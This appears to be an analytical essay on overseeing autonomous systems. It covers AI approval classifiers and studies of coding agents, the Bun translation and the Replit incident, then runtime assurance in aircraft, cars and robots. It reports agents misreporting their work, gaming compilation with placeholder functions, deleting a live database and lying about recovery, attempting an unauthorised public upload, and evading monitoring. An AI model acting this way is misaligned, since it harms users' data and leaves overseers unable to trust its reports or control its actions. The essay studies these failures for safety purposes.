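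The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic withheld these so that neither the agent nor a malicious web page could persuade it to approve something. The classifier also performed worse on overeager actions when it received the extra text. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reading the reasoning helped a monitor catch far more cheating. Reasoning can reveal a bad aim behind an ordinary action, but it can also excuse harm that is visible in the action itself.

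OpenAI has a similar system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 Codex actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. A separate agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would have interrupted a person under manual approval, and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

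The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overeager actions that the researchers had invented for the tests. Invented cases may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of invented data leaks, a third of its miss rate on real overeager actions, although leaks and overeager actions are different kinds of danger.

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with automatic approval. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

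Neither company presents automatic approval as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What users object to

Approval rates don't measure what people think of the work. Baumann and colleagues had an AI model label users' replies in SWE-chat, and found that about 46% of the replies corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The model's labels matched human judgement on whether a reply was an objection 79% of the time, so the 46% figure is approximate. Users objected about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code as when they had written it themselves.

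Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined users' objections more closely in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They analysed 20,574 sessions, some from SWE-chat, and identified 16,118 episodes in which a user corrected the agent or protested. An episode can belong to more than one category.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misunderstood the request | 27% |
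| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% |
| Did more than the user had asked | 10% |
| Ran a faulty command | 3% |

Tests of the code mainly address the fourth row. They can't show, for example, that the agent ignored a request to wait for approval or built a working feature that wasn't the one requested. The third row matters to anyone who reads only the agent's summary, because agents described uploads, tests or features as working when the user's next message showed that they weren't. Objections per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them concerned broken instructions and false reports.

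Most episodes led only to wasted effort or lost trust. About 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted the user's uncommitted work. In five, the damage reached systems outside the project. These proportions are rough, because a model graded severity and its grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

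Failures that nobody noticed are missing from these data. Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the user objected in the chat, so a false report that the user believed looks like a success. This also helps explain why 91% of the visible fixes followed a complaint and agents made only 3% on their own. SWE-chat also misses most cases where a developer abandons an agent's work entirely, because these usually leave no log. Baumann and colleagues cite a later analysis that didn't depend on complaints. It found that agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9%.

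### More code than one person can read

Reviewing the finished change becomes harder as agents write more of it. In 41% of SWE-chat sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the user committed. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Commits from these sessions introduced 0.47 security warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The warnings came from Semgrep, which was right only about half the time in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, so the comparison is better evidence of relative risk than of the number of real vulnerabilities.

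*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, supervised up to 64 copies at a time. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines.

One person reading each new line once in that time would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night. If a careful reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, an assumed figure, the job would take about 2,500 hours, or 63 working weeks. At ten times that speed, it would still take more than six working weeks.

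Sumner relied mostly on other checks. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern, read through the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two AI reviewers, instructed to find faults, examined each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning. Bun's existing tests don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they could also check the new version. On one system, there were more than 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and read many parts of the old and new code side by side.

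When a fault kept recurring, Sumner changed the process instead of repairing the code by hand. Claude was once told to make the code compile and took this as permission to replace the failing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code updated a record inside an assertion, a line that checks a condition. The Rust version looked almost identical, but Rust leaves that kind of assertion out of released software, so the update happened only in the developers' debug builds. A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed the difference.

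This case was well suited to checking the code without reading it, because the old program defined what the new one should do and years of tests already existed. A team that asks an agent for a new feature has neither, so someone has to read the code or write a specification.

### When an agent does damage

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but that rule existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent still had access to the database. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. If that separation keeps an agent from accessing live data, the agent can't delete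 the data even if it ignores its instructions.

The Bun project had a smaller accident about two minutes into the full translation. One copy of Claude ran `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside, and another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back. The next command was `git reset HEAD --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. Each command can be reasonable for someone working alone, but these agents shared a folder. Sumner again relied on written instructions to ban such commands, and he split the work among four copies of the project. For tests that could exhaust the machine, he decided that instructions weren't enough and enforced limits on memory and processor use, though the machine still crashed several times.

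Checking the command alone can't show whether `git reset --hard` will destroy anything, because that depends on what is in the folder. Anthropic's classifier now receives a list of uncommitted changes before it evaluates such a command.

Anthropic's internal log contains similar accidents. In one example adapted from it, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier's rules now treat such a request as too vague to authorise a mass deletion.

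In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. Anthropic's announcement gives three such examples of prevented harm but none of harm that the classifier missed in ordinary use, although the company's own test results imply that it missed some. AI companies choose which incidents to publish, and users mostly report the dramatic ones, so these cases can show how a check worked or failed but not how often.

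## Records from cars, aircraft and working robots

A coding agent can wait while someone checks its next command, but an aircraft has to stay under control while it flies. Aerospace engineers have therefore long paired complex software, which they can't fully verify, with a simpler backup. Records from aircraft and cars cover far more real use than the robot experiments, though they rarely show what would have happened with a different design.

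### A simple controller behind a complicated one

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex arrangement, which combines an advanced controller, a trusted controller and a switch. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The trusted controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. The switch, which also has to be trustworthy, monitors the machine's state and hands control to the trusted controller before the machine becomes unsafe.

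Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a slow, verified one then sorts the result. If the first program was right, the second confirms it in one quick pass. Otherwise, the second corrects the order, and the answer arrives late. This works only if the fast program can reorder the list but not change what is in it, and if a timer stops the fast program when it takes too long.

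To decide when the switch should act, engineers first work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the machine safe. A common method uses a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where x is a list of numbers describing the state, such as position and speed, and P is a matrix. If V never rises under the trusted controller, a machine that starts in the region where V(x) ≤ 1 stays in it. Engineers choose P to make this region as large as possible without crossing any safety limit. The switch has to act while the machine is still inside the region, even if the advanced controller's next command is the worst possible.

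Suppose the warehouse robot is heading for a wall at v = 0.8 metres a second. Its brakes slow it by b = 1 metre per second squared, and the switch checks the distance every T = 0.05 seconds. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates at A = 1 metre per second squared until the next check. The switch can leave it in charge only if the distance to the wall is at least

vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)²/2b.

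The switching distance is about 40 centimetres, including 32 to brake from the present speed. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, they cover another 1.44 metres before it stops, so the switching distance grows to 1.84 metres. The robot would then stop all the time in a busy aisle. The assumption about how people move matters far more here than the interval between checks.

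A control barrier function adjusts the advanced controller's commands, whereas Simplex switches to a trusted controller. In a warehouse robot, the trusted controller may only need to brake, but in an aircraft it has to keep flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The normal controller has to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. The 777 has carried passengers since 1995, but no airline flies it without the secondary controller, so its safety record can't be used to measure how much that controller contributed.

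Engineers now call this family of designs *runtime assurance*. ASTM published a standard for it for drones in 2017 and extended the standard to other aircraft in 2021.

### An override for the last seconds of a dive

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The untrusted controller is the human pilot, who may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. According to Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, flying a working aircraft into the ground had accounted for 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

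The automatic system has one manoeuvre: it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began this manoeuvre now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the software takes over the controls and performs the manoeuvre. The pilot can cancel it; otherwise, the software returns control once the aircraft is clear.

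Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, and so loses 125 metres of height every second. Pulling out of the dive at 5 g takes roughly 210 metres of height. If the aircraft is upside down and must first spend a second rolling upright, it needs about 335 metres in total. A fixed minimum height would therefore be too low for some dives and needlessly high for others.

Acting early would be safer in a dive, but pilots often fly low on purpose, and a sudden pull-up can ruin an attack or cause a collision in formation. The developers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to impede the mission, and to avoid hitting the ground. They treated a recovery as a nuisance if it began while the pilot still had more than about 1.5 seconds to react. In the example, the aircraft loses about 190 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, so the system would have to act between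 roughly 525 and 335 metres above the ground, before allowing for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

By the early 2020s, the system had officially saved 11 pilots and 10 F-16s, and the count has risen since. In one case from 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and the jet dived while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover, until the system pulled the jet out of the dive. These records are unusually convincing because an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed otherwise. They provide less evidence about how often the system interferes when it shouldn't, or about crashes it failed to prevent.

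Auto GCAS tests one safety property against a map of fixed terrain, without needing an explanation of what the pilot intended. Its recovery works in nearly every case. A robot in a crowded kitchen can't rely on a single test against a fixed map, and it has no comparably reliable recovery.

### Learned pilots in a modified F-16

From December 2022, the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt to test unfamiliar flight software. In September 2023, the agents flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The programme changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the course of 21 test flights.

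The agents had limited control of the aircraft. Commands from experimental software pass through the X-62A's own computers before reaching the control surfaces. If the aircraft exceeds set limits, automatic trips disconnect that software and return control to conventional flight software and a safety pilot. The programme also required the agents to follow human pilots' training rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from the other aircraft. DARPA reported that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights.

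That result comes from a small number of closely supervised flights, so it can't establish a low failure rate. If 21 independent flights had no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 13% per flight. The limits also cover only how the aircraft flies, so a learned pilot could stay within every limit on speed, height and distance while pursuing the wrong aircraft, much as the warehouse robot can drive faultlessly to the wrong dock.

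### What a car's software exposes

Self-driving cars differ in how many inspectable steps they have between camera input and steering. Some produce a list of detected objects, a predicted path for each, and a planned trajectory for the car. Others use a single neural network to turn images directly into steering commands.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski et al., 2016) describes a network that Nvidia trained on 72 hours or less of human driving to output only a steering command. The researchers counted each human intervention as six seconds of manual driving, and by that measure the car drove itself about 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey. That is about one intervention every five minutes. An overseer would have had only the steering command to check, and whether a sharp turn is right or disastrous depends on the road.

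To check for a collision, a monitor needs to know where other vehicles are. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give a minimum following distance for a car at speed v behind one at speed w:

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c.

Here ρ is the following car's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b the braking it can rely on, and c the hardest braking of the car in front. If both cars drive at 20 metres a second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum is about 40 metres. The first three terms match those for the warehouse robot and its wall. The last term accounts for the distance the car in front takes to stop.

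| What the driving software outputs | What a monitor can check with it | What the monitor must get elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, predicted paths and a trajectory | Distance to each object along the trajectory | Evidence that the objects are right |
| A trajectory only | Speed and sharpness of turns | Positions of other road users |
| Steering and acceleration | Limits on each command | Positions of other road users and a model of the car's motion |

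The driving rules in AGENTSPEC depended on the same information, because a rule about vehicles within 10 metres cannot be applied without a list of vehicles.

Waymo describes the software behind its driverless robotaxis in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The software passes learned internal representations from perception to planning, as an end-to-end network does, but also produces structured outputs such as objects and road features. Waymo includes these outputs partly to validate the driving while the car is on the road. A separate layer checks the trajectories the learned model generates.

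The planner might rely on the internal codes and make little use of the list of objects, just as a VLA's movement may not depend on its written reasoning. This matters less here, because a check that compares the trajectory with the objects requires the listed positions to be correct but doesn't require the planner to have used them.

Developers of end-to-end driving systems have also added things to check. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in 2025 that its network reduces about two billion tokens of camera images and other input to two tokens, which give the next steering and acceleration. The same network can also produce a map of occupied space and explanations in words. Nvidia went further in the system it presented for Mercedes-Benz cars in January 2026. An end-to-end model does most of the driving, a conventional driving stack runs beside it, and an evaluator chooses between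 them based on how safe it rates the situation. This is close to Simplex, but the conventional stack is also a large and complicated program, so it is much harder to verify than a 5 g pull-up.

### When the intermediate outputs were wrong

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the failure from the car's stored outputs. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was over 100 metres away. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a feature meant to prevent needless emergency braking delayed any response by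 a second.

A monitor that relied on those predicted paths would also have failed to detect the danger. The car had Volvo's emergency braking as an independent backup, but Uber had disabled it while Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

A backup can also make things worse if it relies on wrong information about the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Staying there would have been the safe action, but its software wrongly classed the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi therefore began its standard safe response, pulling over, and dragged her about six metres.

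These cases show how two designs failed, and both failures were better documented because the software had readable intermediate outputs. We can't tell from them whether such designs fail more or less often than end-to-end ones.

### What regulators require, and what crash rates can't settle

Regulators mostly set requirements for the car's behaviour and leave the choice of output level to the manufacturer. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 kilometres an hour. It also requires the car to record events such as switching the system on, emergency manoeuvres and requests for the driver to take over, but not a list of detected objects. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its safety standard. The main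 US federal requirement specific to automated driving, in force since 2021, is to report certain crashes.

Crash rates can't show which level is safer either. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human benchmarks and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. This is good evidence for the safety of the whole system, including its sensors, maps and choice of cities, but it doesn't show how much keeping structured outputs contributed.

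Comparing Waymo with Tesla would not isolate it. Waymo uses lidar and radar as well as cameras, and operates in areas it has mapped. Tesla relies on cameras. Most of its miles come from customers' cars, on roads the customers choose, with a driver who is supposed to step in. Each intervention may prevent a crash that would otherwise count against the software. The companies also count crashes differently.

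A simulator can hold most of this constant. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner and colleagues gave planners the same traffic and the same exact object positions. One rule-based planner generated 15 trajectories, simulated each and chose the one with the best score. It outperformed the learned planners of the time. The result supports checking trajectories before using them, but because the planners received exact positions, the test excluded the perception errors that mattered most in Tempe.

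### Robots on a production line

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, is a VLA, so its outputs are motor commands. According to Ariel Blanco's *Gemini Robotics 2.5: el modelo VLA de DeepMind* (2026), an article on Donweb's company blog, DeepMind reported 96% success in a trial on an existing Mercedes-Benz production line, where Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids collected car parts and sorted mixed metal brackets. A separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the steps and adapted to changes, while the VLA moved the arms and hands. An overseer could therefore follow the steps of the job, but the VLA chose the grip and path.

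The safety layers are also at different levels. When DeepMind announced the first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it said they could work with conventional controllers that avoid collisions, limit contact forces and keep a robot stable. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) again describes combining traditional physical safety measures with safeguards in the AI models.

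The planning model, which sits above the action model, can refuse or interrupt work. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark from the July release that tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands from the action model and reports impossible tasks. With version 2.5, DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests resistance to adversarial requests. DeepMind reported 99.5% resistance, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) attributes that figure to Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, so it doesn't measure the VLA's movements.

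Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates version 2.5, states that the feature that halts a robot when a person comes near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Safety-rated equipment must keep dangerous failures below a set limit, which is one per million hours of operation at the level industrial robots commonly need. A laser scanner that cuts the motors' power can meet such a limit because it does one simple job.

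DeepMind reports that safe task completion improved in version 2.5 by 33% around obstacles and by 43% near people. These are average improvements. Like the 96% success rate, they can't replace a limit on dangerous failures, because a robot can improve greatly on average and still be too unreliable to act as its own emergency stop.

### Language models and a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis's November 2026 test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The language models worked inside the same kind of software that coding agents use. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each one with a fresh copy of those files.

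GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of three tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

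The models wrote code, which other software had to turn into movement. A humanoid needs balance corrections many times a second, and a language model is too slow to supply each one. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, attributes this delay to slow reasoning and limited internet speeds. The corrections therefore have to come from software that runs between the model's decisions, either a ready-made controller or code the model wrote in advance.

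Earlier tests by Anthropic suggest how much this choice matters. Models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. At the time, no leading model could control a humanoid without such a controller. As with `goto` in the warehouse, whoever approves the code also relies on the controller that carries it out.

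After practice and before the robot enters a new room, a reviewer could read the saved notes, run the saved code in other simulated rooms and add a speed limit. This review wouldn't cover any code the model writes after it sees the new room, so that code would need its own check before it runs.
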